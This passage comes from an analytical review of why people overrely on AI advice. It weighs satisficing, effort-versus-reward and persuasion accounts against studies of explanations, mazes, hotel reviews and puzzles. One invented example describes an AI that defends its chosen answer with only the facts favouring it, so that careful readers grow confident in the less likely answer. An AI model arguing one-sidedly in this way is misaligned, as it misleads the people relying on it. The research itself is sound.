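| Ana | 0.85 | 0.85 | Keeps her answer and ignores the explanation |
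| Beth | 0.40 | 0.85 | Adopts the AI's answer unread |
| Carla | 0.50 | 0.60 | Reads until she is at least 80% sure |

Ana and Beth have the same standard and the same trust in the AI, though an observer might call Ana stubborn and Beth gullible. All three people would read if they wanted to be 90% sure, and none would if 60% were enough.

The rule differs from fully rational choice because the three women do not combine what they know. If Ana and the AI are each right 85% of the time and they disagree, their answers are equally likely to be right, so each has at most a 50% chance of being right. Someone who took this into account would read the explanation, but Ana doesn't read it because she stops before she considers the AI's answer.

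The order in which people consider answers therefore matters. If Ana asks the chatbot before working on the question, she will find its answer good enough and never form her own. She would then look overreliant, but she would look underreliant in an experiment that made her answer first. Simon pointed out that his rule makes precise predictions only when we know the order in which people examine options. With AI advice, the design of the interface or the experiment often determines that order.

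Carla's trust of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 that the AI is right. If each step of the explanation that seems sound doubles these odds, they rise to 3 after one step, a probability of 0.75, and to 6 after two, a probability of about 0.86. She then stops and adopts the answer. If a step had seemed wrong, her confidence would have fallen and she would have kept reading or gone back to her own answer.

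Longer text could make Carla stop sooner. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations. If seeing a long, orderly explanation raises Carla's trust from 0.6 to 0.75, she needs to read only one step. If it raises her trust to 0.8, she reads nothing. Length then works as a cue, and satisficing explains why she does not check whether the cue was right.

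Carla could also leave more of a longer text unread, even if its appearance has no effect on her. If the explanation has six steps and the fifth is wrong, she will adopt the answer without reaching the mistake, but she might catch the same mistake in the first step. Changing where the mistake appears would therefore test the account, because people who judge only by length should be equally confident wherever it is.

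But length can also make people read more. If the explanation is so padded that each step raises the odds by only a fifth, Carla needs six steps to reach 0.8. She may read them all, or give up and settle for less certainty. So satisficing alone does not predict that longer advice increases reliance. The effect depends on how confident people are at the start and how much each part of the text adds.

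### Machine-learning practitioners with and without explanations

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed published attempt to find satisficing in how people use explanations of AI. Kaur and colleagues studied interpretability tools, which are programs that show how a machine-learning model reaches its predictions. They recruited 119 people with experience of machine learning, including data scientists, engineers and researchers, and paid each $25.

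The participants examined a model that used American census data from 1994 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. For one question, they saw a person's details and a chart of how each detail had raised or lowered the prediction, and had to choose what the model had predicted and why. The right answer was an income above $50,000, because the positive influences outweighed the negative ones. One tempting wrong answer was based on a large negative value in the chart, and another on the fact that the person had never married.

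Kaur and colleagues assigned participants to five groups. One group had no interpretability tool and had to find or write code to see how the model worked, with some hints and links. Two groups had ready-made static charts, either from a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to show each input's effect directly, or from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The last two groups had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let them explore similar charts and change the inputs.

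| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Reported effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| Static charts, GAM | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| Static charts, SHAP | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

People with tools spent about a fifth as long on the questions as people without them. They also scored lower, averaging 42.3% compared with 59.2%. Kaur and colleagues report this as 17% less accurate, meaning 17 percentage points, which is a 28% fall relative to the score of the group without tools.

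Kaur and colleagues explain the results with bounded rationality, Simon's view that people reason within limits. Like earlier research, they treat time and effort as signs of satisficing. Before collecting data, they predicted that people with static charts would spend less time and effort, use fewer hints, answer less accurately, and choose answers that were plausible rather than accurate. The results agreed with all five predictions. Participants said the charts were easy to understand and matched common sense, and Kaur and colleagues conclude that this kept participants from exploring further.

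The experiment's two interactive tools came closest to longer advice, since they offered more information and more ways to examine it. Kaur and colleagues expected people to spend more time with these tools and answer more accurately, but people did neither. They did report more effort than people with static charts, and one participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Evidently, people do not always spend longer on an explanation when it contains more material.

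### Other explanations for the results

Participants without tools spent some of their extra time reading documentation and writing code rather than thinking about the answers. Their times also varied widely, with an average of 19.7 minutes and a standard deviation of 17.3, so a few very slow participants could have raised the average substantially. Writing code may also have taught them how the model worked, which would explain their better answers even if they were satisfied with an answer just as soon as other participants.

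The questions may have favoured this group too. Each had a wrong option designed to look right to someone glancing at the charts. On at least one question, people with tools saw the chart next to the options, while people without tools saw it only if they opened a hint.

People may also have misunderstood the charts, in which case they could have answered wrongly however long they looked. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine the same kind of census data with GAM or SHAP charts, and surveyed another 197. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools too much because the tools were publicly available and produced visualizations. In one test, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four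 of the 11 noticed the problem.

The scores in the 2024 experiment fit this explanation as well as they fit satisficing. Two of the five options for each question counted as right, so random guessing would average 40%. The groups with tools scored between 40.9% and 44.2%. Participants may have stopped too early, misunderstood what they saw, or hardly tried, since everyone received the same $25 regardless of their answers. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that paying for performance might have improved the results, and that they cannot be sure their measures reflect bounded rationality.

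They also found that people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (r = −0.25). We would expect this from the sufficiency principle if people who feel sure stop looking. But the correlation combines all five groups, and the group without tools was both less confident and more accurate than the others. That difference could have produced the correlation even if confidence was unrelated to accuracy within each group.

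The experiment also provides little evidence about reliance, because participants had no recommended answer to accept or reject, and the explanations were mostly charts. It shows that ready-made explanations can lead people to spend less time on a problem and understand it less well, but not whether a longer written explanation makes them more likely to follow an AI's answer.

### Whether satisficing can explain anything

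A critic could say that satisficing fits any result, because we can assume a high aspiration level if someone reads the whole explanation and a low one if she reads none of it. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, a review of the 1955 paper and its influence, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) accept that satisficing depends so much on context that its testable consequences may be unclear. They add that there is no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels change.

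A weakness of Kaur and colleagues' experiment with machine-learning practitioners is that they give opposite reasons why people settled for a good-enough answer. They say people with static charts did so because the charts were easy, and people with interactive tools did so because the tools were hard. They came up with the second explanation after their prediction about those tools had failed.

A user who has received many good answers from a chatbot should trust it more, which would make her stop sooner. But according to Simon, finding satisfactory answers easily should also raise her aspiration level, which would make her stop later. Here too, the account can explain either result unless researchers measure trust and aspiration level separately.

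Researchers can answer the critic by measuring the aspiration level before seeing what people do. This is possible in at least some settings, and Giarlotta and Petralia describe work by Güth (2010) that includes an experimental test of people's aspirations. With AI advice, researchers could ask participants how sure they are of their own answer, how often they expect the AI to be right, and how sure they want to be. They could use these three numbers to predict who reads the explanation. If people like Ana read as much as people like Carla, the rule would be wrong. Asking the questions might make people think harder, so another group could skip them and receive a randomly chosen bonus for right answers. The bonus should raise the aspiration level without any mention of confidence.

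Researchers can also penalize a theory for being too permissive. Giarlotta and Petralia describe a measure that Selten proposed in 1991:

predictive success = share of results the theory predicts correctly − share of possible results it allows

A theory's score is the share of answers it predicts correctly minus the share of possible answers it allows, so a theory that allows every answer scores 1 − 1 = 0. Kaur and colleagues predicted that people with static charts would choose plausible options, and they did so in 138 of 245 answers (56%). But three of the five options for each question counted as plausible, so the score is 0.56 − 0.60 = −0.04, slightly below the zero expected if people chose at random. Comparing the groups gives the theory more support, because people without tools chose plausible options only 39% of the time and mostly picked the fully accurate option.

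Another difficulty is that satisficing may be a form of optimizing. If people weigh the effort of further thought against its benefits, stopping early can be the best choice overall, and Giarlotta and Petralia note that this brings back the standard theory of maximization. Simon replied that people generally do not know how much effort further search would take. On this point, satisficing differs from the view that people weigh effort against reward, because Carla stops when she is sure enough, without asking whether the next paragraph would be worth reading.

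### When stopping early is sensible

Accepting an answer without reading the explanation can also be a good decision. On her own, Beth expects to be right 40% of the time. If the AI really is right 85% of the time, she more than doubles her chances by copying its answer and exceeds the standard she set herself. She might do better by reading the explanation, but stopping at a good-enough answer is not a mistake just because a better one might exist. Kaur and colleagues similarly say that bounded rationality leads to good or bad results depending on the rules of thumb people use.

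This defence depends on how accurately Beth judges the AI's reliability. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, she will stop just as early and feel just as sure, but fall well short of her standard without knowing it.

Even an accurate overall figure can mislead Beth about a particular question. Suppose the AI answers 100 questions and gets 85 right: 67 of the 70 on common topics and 18 of the 30 on unusual ones. Beth can safely accept its answers on common topics, where it is right 96% of the time. On unusual topics it is right only 60% of the time, so by her own standard she should read the explanation, but she will do that only if she can tell the two kinds of question apart.

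## The view that people weigh effort against reward

Whether Beth should read an explanation also depends on how long that would take and how much a right answer is worth to her. On the effort-reward account, people consider both. They can accept the AI's answer without checking it, check it, or work alone, and they choose the strategy with the best balance between likely earnings and effort. The length of the advice then matters mainly because it affects how long checking takes.

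### Thinking as work

In the 1980s, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people choose a method for making a decision. Someone renting a flat can compare every flat on every feature, or take the cheapest. The first method usually leads to a better choice but takes more work. Payne and his colleagues used computer simulations to compare the accuracy and effort of different methods, and argued that people adapt their method to the situation.

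Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick later described thinking as a kind of labour. People tend to avoid mentally demanding tasks when they have an easier option, but they will think harder for a higher reward. Vasconcelos et al. applied these ideas to AI advice. They claim only that people are more inclined to use a strategy when it becomes easier or more rewarding than the alternatives, not that people calculate this consciously.

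A satisficing person compares one option with a standard, whereas on this account she compares strategies with each other. If Beth satisfices, she will accept the AI's answer unread even if checking would take two seconds. If she weighs effort against reward, she will spend the two seconds as long as a right answer is worth something to her. Carla, who trusts the AI less, reads the explanation if she satisfices. If she weighs effort against reward, she will accept the answer unread when little depends on it. (A satisficing Carla might do the same if low stakes also lowered her standard, so the clearer test is to change how long checking takes.)

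### A worked example

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents. The AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who checks its answer ends up right 95% of the time. She values her time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second.

value of a strategy = chance of being right × reward − seconds spent × value of a second

The table compares four strategies and then repeats the calculation for a reward of 1 cent. The text has 125 words, which take 37.5 seconds to read at 200 words a minute.

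| Strategy | Chance of being right | Seconds | Value if the reward is 50 cents | Value if the reward is 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unread | 80% | 0 | 40.00 | 0.80 |
| Check a text | 95% | 37.5 | 35.00 | −11.55 |
| Check a graphic | 95% | 10 | 44.17 | −2.38 |
| Work alone | 85% | 60 | 22.50 | −19.15 |

When 50 cents are at stake, accepting the answer without checking it is worth 40 cents to her. Checking it against a text is worth only 35 cents, so she should check only if she has a graphic, which raises the value of checking to about 44 cents. With either format, checking adds 15 percentage points to her chance of being right, which is worth 7.5 cents, or 22.5 seconds of her time. She can read 75 words in that time, so checking a longer text costs her more than it earns.

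If the reward is 1 cent, the same 15 points justify less than half a second of checking, so she should accept the answer whichever explanation comes with it. The graphic is worth checking once the reward reaches about 22 cents, and the text once it reaches about 83 cents. Replacing one with the other therefore changes her choice only if the reward is between these two amounts. An experiment with lower or higher stakes could find no effect of length even if the account were correct.

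On the effort-reward account, an answer's length matters only through its effect on how long the answer takes to check. If a 200-word answer begins by pointing to the sentence in a document that settles the question, a reader might check it in ten seconds by looking up that sentence and skipping the rest. The effort-reward account predicts that people will often check such an answer, while the length-cue account predicts that they will trust it more than a shorter one.

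The example also suggests why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. Without the text, she would have to solve the problem herself to check the answer, which takes 60 seconds. Checking the text takes 37.5 seconds, which is still too long, so she accepts the answer without checking it in either case. Vasconcelos et al. argue that the explanations in earlier experiments also saved people too little effort. In one experiment, reading the explanation for an answer to a reading-comprehension question took about as much effort as answering the question. In another, the AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, which people found about as hard to judge as the whole meal.

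People have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time and checking still raises her accuracy to 95%, the improvement is worth only 7.5 seconds of her time, so even the graphic takes too long.

With the original figures, a longer text could also raise a whole group's overreliance. A person who accepts everything follows all of the AI's wrong answers. The AI is right 80% of the time and a person who checks is right 95% of the time, so if she keeps all the right answers, she corrects three-quarters of the wrong ones and follows the other quarter. If 60% of people check, the group follows 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 25% = 55% of wrong answers. If a longer text reduces the share who check to 20%, overreliance rises to 85%.

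### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos et al. tested this view on 731 online workers, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants first practised alone and with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback in the main part. They saw the AI's recommendation from the start, so overreliance here means choosing the AI's exit when it was wrong. Someone guessing at random would choose that exit 25% of the time.

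Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, left, up, right, down"). When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error.

The table gives the main comparisons as odds ratios. The published estimates appear to be logarithms of odds ratios, and the table converts them on that assumption. A ratio of 5.7 means the odds of following wrong advice were 5.7 times as high in the first condition as in the second. Someone who followed wrong advice half the time in the first condition would follow it about 15% of the time in the second.

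| Study | Mazes | Conditions compared | People compared | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Bare answer, highlighted route | 170 | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| 1 | Medium | Bare answer, highlighted route | The same 170 | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| 1 | Hard | Bare answer, highlighted route | 170 | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| 2 | Medium | Written route, highlighted route | 170 | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
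| 2 | Hard | Written route, highlighted route | 170 | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| 4 | Hard | Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents | 114 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |
| 4 | Hard | Bare answer, highlighted route | 114 | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |

In the first study (340 people), participants who saw only the AI's answer overrelied on it much more in medium mazes than in easy ones. This fits the view that people weigh effort against reward, because a larger maze takes more effort to solve but copying the AI's answer does not. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where it saved the most work.

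Vasconcelos et al. also predicted that the highlighted route would reduce overreliance on medium mazes. This prediction failed, because the estimate was in the expected direction but its interval includes no effect. They suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the explanation to save much effort. That may be true, but the account does not specify in advance how hard a maze must be. They also count the result for easy mazes as a successful prediction of no difference, but its interval runs from a fifth of the odds to almost nine times the odds, so the data do not rule out a large effect in either direction.

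In the second study, Vasconcelos et al. showed written routes to 170 new participants and compared them with the participants who had seen highlighted routes in the first study. People with written routes followed wrong advice much more often. They did no better or worse than people who saw only an answer, at any level of difficulty. On the effort-reward account, the written steps gave people little reason to change strategy, because matching a long list of directions to a maze takes about as much work as solving the maze.

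This comparison is the closest of the five to a test of longer advice, but it changed the form of the explanation as well as its length. Mazes are visual, so written directions are at an unusual disadvantage. A written argument may be the easiest kind of explanation to check when the question itself is about an argument, as in the puzzle about bicycle helmets.

The third study tested whether overreliance would disappear if the AI's errors were very easy to see. One new group of 16 people saw a highlighted route that stopped where it hit a wall. A second new group of 15 saw the part of the route beyond the wall in blue. The second group never followed wrong advice. The first group overrelied less than people given only an answer or a written route, but not clearly less than people given an ordinary highlighted route.

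Fifteen people are too few to conclude that such a design would eliminate overreliance. If 18% of people were prone to follow wrong advice even with the blue line, a random group of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong. Participants could have learned this during practice, so they may have rejected the blue routes without looking at the walls. The result shows that people reject advice they can see is wrong, which we would expect whether or not they weigh effort against reward.

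In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. People followed wrong advice less often when the bonus was 50 cents. Half of them saw only the AI's answer and half saw a highlighted route, which again reduced overreliance. Because everyone experienced both bonuses, the contrast may have made the money more noticeable than if each person had been offered only one.

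The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. The researchers adjusted the lower amount over five choices to find the amount that made the two offers equally attractive to each person. Someone indifferent between 100 credits without an explanation and 70 with one values the explanation at 30 credits.

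One group of 38 people valued highlighted routes about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones. Another group of 38 valued highlighted routes on medium mazes about 19 credits more than written ones. On medium mazes 100 credits paid 10 cents, so that second difference was worth just under 2 cents, or about six seconds' pay at $12 an hour. Under the published formula for adjusting the offers, a person who accepts 50 credits and then 25 would next be offered 37.5, when the next offer should be below 25. If the researchers used the formula as printed, some of the values are inaccurate.

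People can also want an explanation without using it to check the answer. They were willing to give up money for highlighted routes on medium mazes, even though the routes had not clearly reduced overreliance on those mazes. They may have paid because seeing a route made them more comfortable accepting the AI's answer.

### What the mazes leave open

The first three of the five studies share many participants. The second study reused half of the first study's participants, and 255 of the 286 people in the third came from the first two. If the people who saw highlighted routes in the first study were unusual, this would have affected the results of all three. The fourth study provides the best independent support because it found the benefit of highlighted routes again with new participants.

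Workers in the first three studies received $4 for about 20 minutes, no matter how many mazes they solved. In the worked example, a person who earns nothing extra for a right answer should never check. Yet highlighted routes reduced overreliance in these studies, so some people must have cared about being right for other reasons. A few said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do the job properly. The account can include such motives as rewards, but researchers then have to measure them before they can predict who will check.

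Vasconcelos et al. had earlier started two studies that are more relevant to the length of text, using questions about Wikipedia passages. Easy questions came with one paragraph and hard ones with five. The researchers stopped both studies early because the effects looked small. Participants' comments suggested that five paragraphs took little more effort than one, because people could skim them for key words. Among those given the longer passages and no explanation, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched.

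The researchers also changed their theory after these studies. They had assumed that explanations add effort to easy tasks, but later decided that explanations only fail to reduce it. The maze studies properly tested the revised theory, since the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance. But they had to find a suitable task before the predictions held, which is worrying. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have questions more like the Wikipedia ones than like a maze.

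These results are also hard to apply in practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) quotes Helena Vasconcelos as saying that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to verify than doing the task. In a maze, a route proves that an exit is right and anyone can check it, but few answers about medicine or law have proof that is so easy to check.

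Research on advice without explanations also suggests that people rely on AI more when the task is harder. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments, with 1,500 participants in all, in which people estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. The advice supposedly came from either an algorithm or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, participants gave advice from either source about 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. The increase was about 0.04 larger when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

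The effort-reward account predicts this increase, but so do simpler explanations. People were less accurate and less confident on the hard photographs, and the advice in the first experiment was always correct. They would have had good reason to follow it more closely even if counting faces had taken no effort. To isolate effort, researchers would have to make a task more tedious without making people less accurate.

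### When people misjudge the effort

The worked example uses the actual time each strategy takes, but people have to choose a strategy before they know how long it will take. The woman might expect the graphic to take 30 seconds to check when it would take 10. Checking would then seem to be worth 37.5 cents, less than the 40 cents she expects from accepting the answer, so she would accept it without checking, even though checking was the better choice. A long answer could have the same effect if it looks harder to check than it is.

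In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well people estimate the time and effort that AI saves. Their three studies, with 2,691 participants, used short tasks such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or summarizing a brief article. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and people could do all of them alone in under five minutes.

In the first study (498 people), participants could ask a chatbot for help with each task. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group that only stated a preference chose it for 33%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. People who used the chatbot were no faster on average than people who worked alone, and they reported slightly more mental effort.

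The second study suggests a reason. One group of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group of 1,001 did them, either alone or with a chatbot they had to use.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted seconds | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual seconds | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People were nearly right about how long they would take alone but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. The saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier tasks, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer. They spent about 49 seconds writing their requests and 38 seconds dealing with the replies, and a model that answered instantly would not have removed that time.

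People misjudged effort in a different way. They correctly expected tasks with AI to be easy but overestimated how hard it would be to work alone. They predicted that AI would reduce their effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but the actual reduction was 0.62.

In the third study, Yu and colleagues had 592 people first do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks. Everyone then did two easy tasks, choosing whether to use the chatbot. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, even though people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer than people who did not. They had therefore not learned from trying the chatbot how much time it added.

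These results are a problem for the idea that people weigh effort accurately, but people may still weigh the effort they expect. Many of Yu and colleagues' participants said they chose their method because it was faster, whichever method they chose. Some may also have wanted something other than speed, since a few used the chatbot only to double-check an answer or out of curiosity. In the second study, the researchers excluded 4.7% of answers as wrong or poor when people worked alone and 2.3% when they used AI, so the chatbot may have slightly improved the answers. Repeated use in the third study could also be inertia, since people often continue with the method they have just used.

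The studies looked at whether people ask an AI for help. They didn't look at whether people check its answers, and no participant estimated how long checking would take. If people overestimate the effort of checking, as they do with working alone, they will accept too many answers unread. They may start reading long explanations and give up partway if they underestimate it. In either case, the effect of length would depend on how a text looks as well as on how long it takes to check.

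### Bonuses, penalties and deadlines

In the maze study, raising the bonus reduced overreliance. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found no such benefit from higher stakes. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for half of the reviews. Each person worked under three conditions:

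- 50 cents for each right answer
- 50 cents for each right answer, and a loss of 80 cents for each wrong one
- 50 cents for each right answer given within 30 seconds

About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, and the rest saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written.

Haduong and Smith expected the penalty to make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. On average, people with written explanations did worse at both under the penalty. Their relative AI reliance fell by 5%, meaning they followed less of the right advice, and their relative self-reliance fell by 8%, meaning they followed more of the wrong advice. Relative self-reliance also fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation. These declines are uncertain, because the penalty had a statistically significant effect only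 on overall accuracy, not on either rate. People spent about 30 seconds on each review whether or not they could lose money.

The worked example suggests why a penalty might fail here when a bonus worked with mazes. In a maze, anyone who follows the highlighted route can see whether it crosses a wall. People judging these reviews without help are right about 55% of the time, and an explanation gives them little to check. ChatGPT wrote a reason for whichever verdict the AI had given, so it could argue equally well for a wrong one. A right answer wins 50 cents and a wrong one loses 80, a difference of $1.30. If careful thought raises a person's chance of being right by only 2 percentage points, it is worth 2.6 cents, or about eight seconds of their time.

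This explanation fits both results, but nobody predicted it beforehand. The penalty may also have worried participants less than it appears, because the researchers topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than the guaranteed $20 an hour.

The time limit made overall accuracy slightly worse. People used only about 20 of their 30 seconds per review, and Haduong and Smith attribute the worse results to rushing. A deadline can thus make people think less even when it leaves them enough time.

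### Cognitive surrender

Some researchers doubt that people who accept an AI's answer are weighing effort against reward. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately hand over part of a task, as when they use a calculator. They argue that people who surrender are doing more than saving effort, because the AI's fluent and confident answers seem authoritative and make them less likely to notice that they should think further.

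Their three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment (359 people), participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

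The third experiment tested whether rewards would help. Of 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got no bonuses or feedback. The table shows what people did after consulting the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
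| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with bonuses and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often as people without them. They also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. That probably required them to think about the puzzles. Even so, they followed wrong advice most of the time.

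Shaw and Nave combined the money and the feedback, so we cannot tell which made the difference. The effort-reward account suggests that the feedback could matter more. Suppose a person believes that the chatbot is right 90% of the time and that she could reach 95% by checking. At 20 cents per answer (ignoring the lottery), checking is worth 1 cent, or three seconds of her time. If she learns from feedback that the chatbot is right only half the time, checking is worth 9 cents, or 27 seconds, even though the reward per answer is the same. An experiment with four groups (neither, money only, feedback only, both) would separate the two effects.

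In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had 30 seconds to solve each puzzle. If people weigh effort against reward, a deadline should make them more willing to accept an answer. The people with a deadline consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without one, and followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%. Neither figure rose as predicted. Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of all three experiments suggests that the deadline mainly made it harder to find a better answer. Under time pressure, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure.

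It is also unclear whether surrender differs from a sensible decision not to check. Shaw and Nave classify people as surrendering if they consult the chatbot and follow its wrong answer. This includes people who found the chatbot's reasons convincing and people who decided an unpaid puzzle was not worth the effort.

Their best evidence that people were not just saving effort may be that people became more confident. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should remain aware that the answer might be wrong. But the participants could not know how often this chatbot erred. If their experience with other chatbots had led them to expect correct answers, they could have weighed effort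 against reward and still felt confident.

### Weighing once or every time

People might also weigh effort against reward only occasionally and otherwise act from habit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely think analytically about each recommendation and instead develop general rules about when to follow an AI. In the paper's experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos et al. interpret cognitive forcing as making it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

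A general rule has an advantage over weighing each case, because deciding whether an explanation is worth reading takes effort. A person can't know what she would learn from it until she has read some of it. After a few good answers, she might conclude that the chatbot is reliable enough for this kind of question and stop considering whether to check.

The maze studies cannot distinguish these possibilities because each participant saw only one type of explanation and the bonus changed only once, halfway through the session. People could have chosen a strategy early and kept to it. Researchers could test this by mixing quick-to-check and slow-to-check explanations in an unpredictable order. People who weigh each case would check the quick ones more often, while people with a fixed habit would check both equally often. If habit dominates, one long answer among many short ones will hardly affect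 whether a person checks it, but people could learn to stop checking altogether if a chatbot always writes at length.

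## The view that people read the explanation and are persuaded by it

On the persuasion account, people judge the reasons an AI gives, find them convincing and change their answer. Longer advice would change more minds because it contains more reasons, even when the answer is wrong, if the reasons sound as plausible as those for a right answer. Someone who follows wrong advice may therefore have read all of it and thought about it. For example, a person who picked the weaker option in the neutron-star puzzle may have carefully weighed the fluent paragraph in its favour.

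An invented example shows how careful reading can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a reader initially considers them equally likely. Ten facts bear on the question. Four favour A and six favour B, and each fact doubles the odds of the answer it favours. Someone who knew all ten would put the odds at 2⁶ ÷ 2⁴ = 4 to 1 for B, a probability of 80%. But an AI that has settled on A will defend it with facts that favour A. After reading two of them, the reader puts the odds at 4 to 1 for A (80%). After all four, she puts them at 16 to 1 (94%).

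All four facts are true and she gives each the right weight, but the longer explanation still makes her more confident in A, the less likely answer. She mistakenly treats the facts as a fair sample, when the AI chose them because they support A. She needs to hear the facts that support B, because rereading the same four more slowly would not help her.

The satisficing and effort-reward accounts both attribute overreliance to people reading or checking too little. If the persuasion account is right, people can overrely on AI advice even when they think carefully about it, and getting them to spend more time on the text may do nothing to prevent this.

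### Telling persuasion from a length cue

The persuasion account and the length-cue account both predict that people will agree more with longer advice. Researchers can separate the two by varying what the extra text contains. The table shows how agreement should change for three kinds of reader.

| Text added | Reader who goes by length | Reader who counts reasons | Reader who judges reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
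| Padding that repeats the answer | Rises | No change | No change |
| Weak reasons | Rises | Rises | Little change, or falls |
| Strong reasons | Rises | Rises | Rises |

A reader who counts reasons has to read enough to recognise a new one but does not judge whether it is good. So if padding that adds no new reasons fails to persuade people, they are not responding to length alone, but they may still be counting reasons without thinking about them. Adding weak reasons tests whether people think about the reasons, as long as they know enough to see that the added ones are weak. Otherwise, they will respond to weak reasons as they do to good ones, however hard they think.

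Researchers can also take the text away and ask people to repeat the reasons. Someone who judged the advice by its length should be able to repeat few of them. This test is less decisive, because people can remember a reason that did not sway them and forget one that did.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. A fictitious AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Participants did not learn which answers were right. Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write an explanation of up to 180 words for both the right and wrong answer to each question. They showed Theta's answer with or without the explanation, and with or without three links to sources.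 Each person saw all eight combinations of answer accuracy, explanation and sources once.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 when it was wrong, and made people more confident in both cases. Sources alone were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

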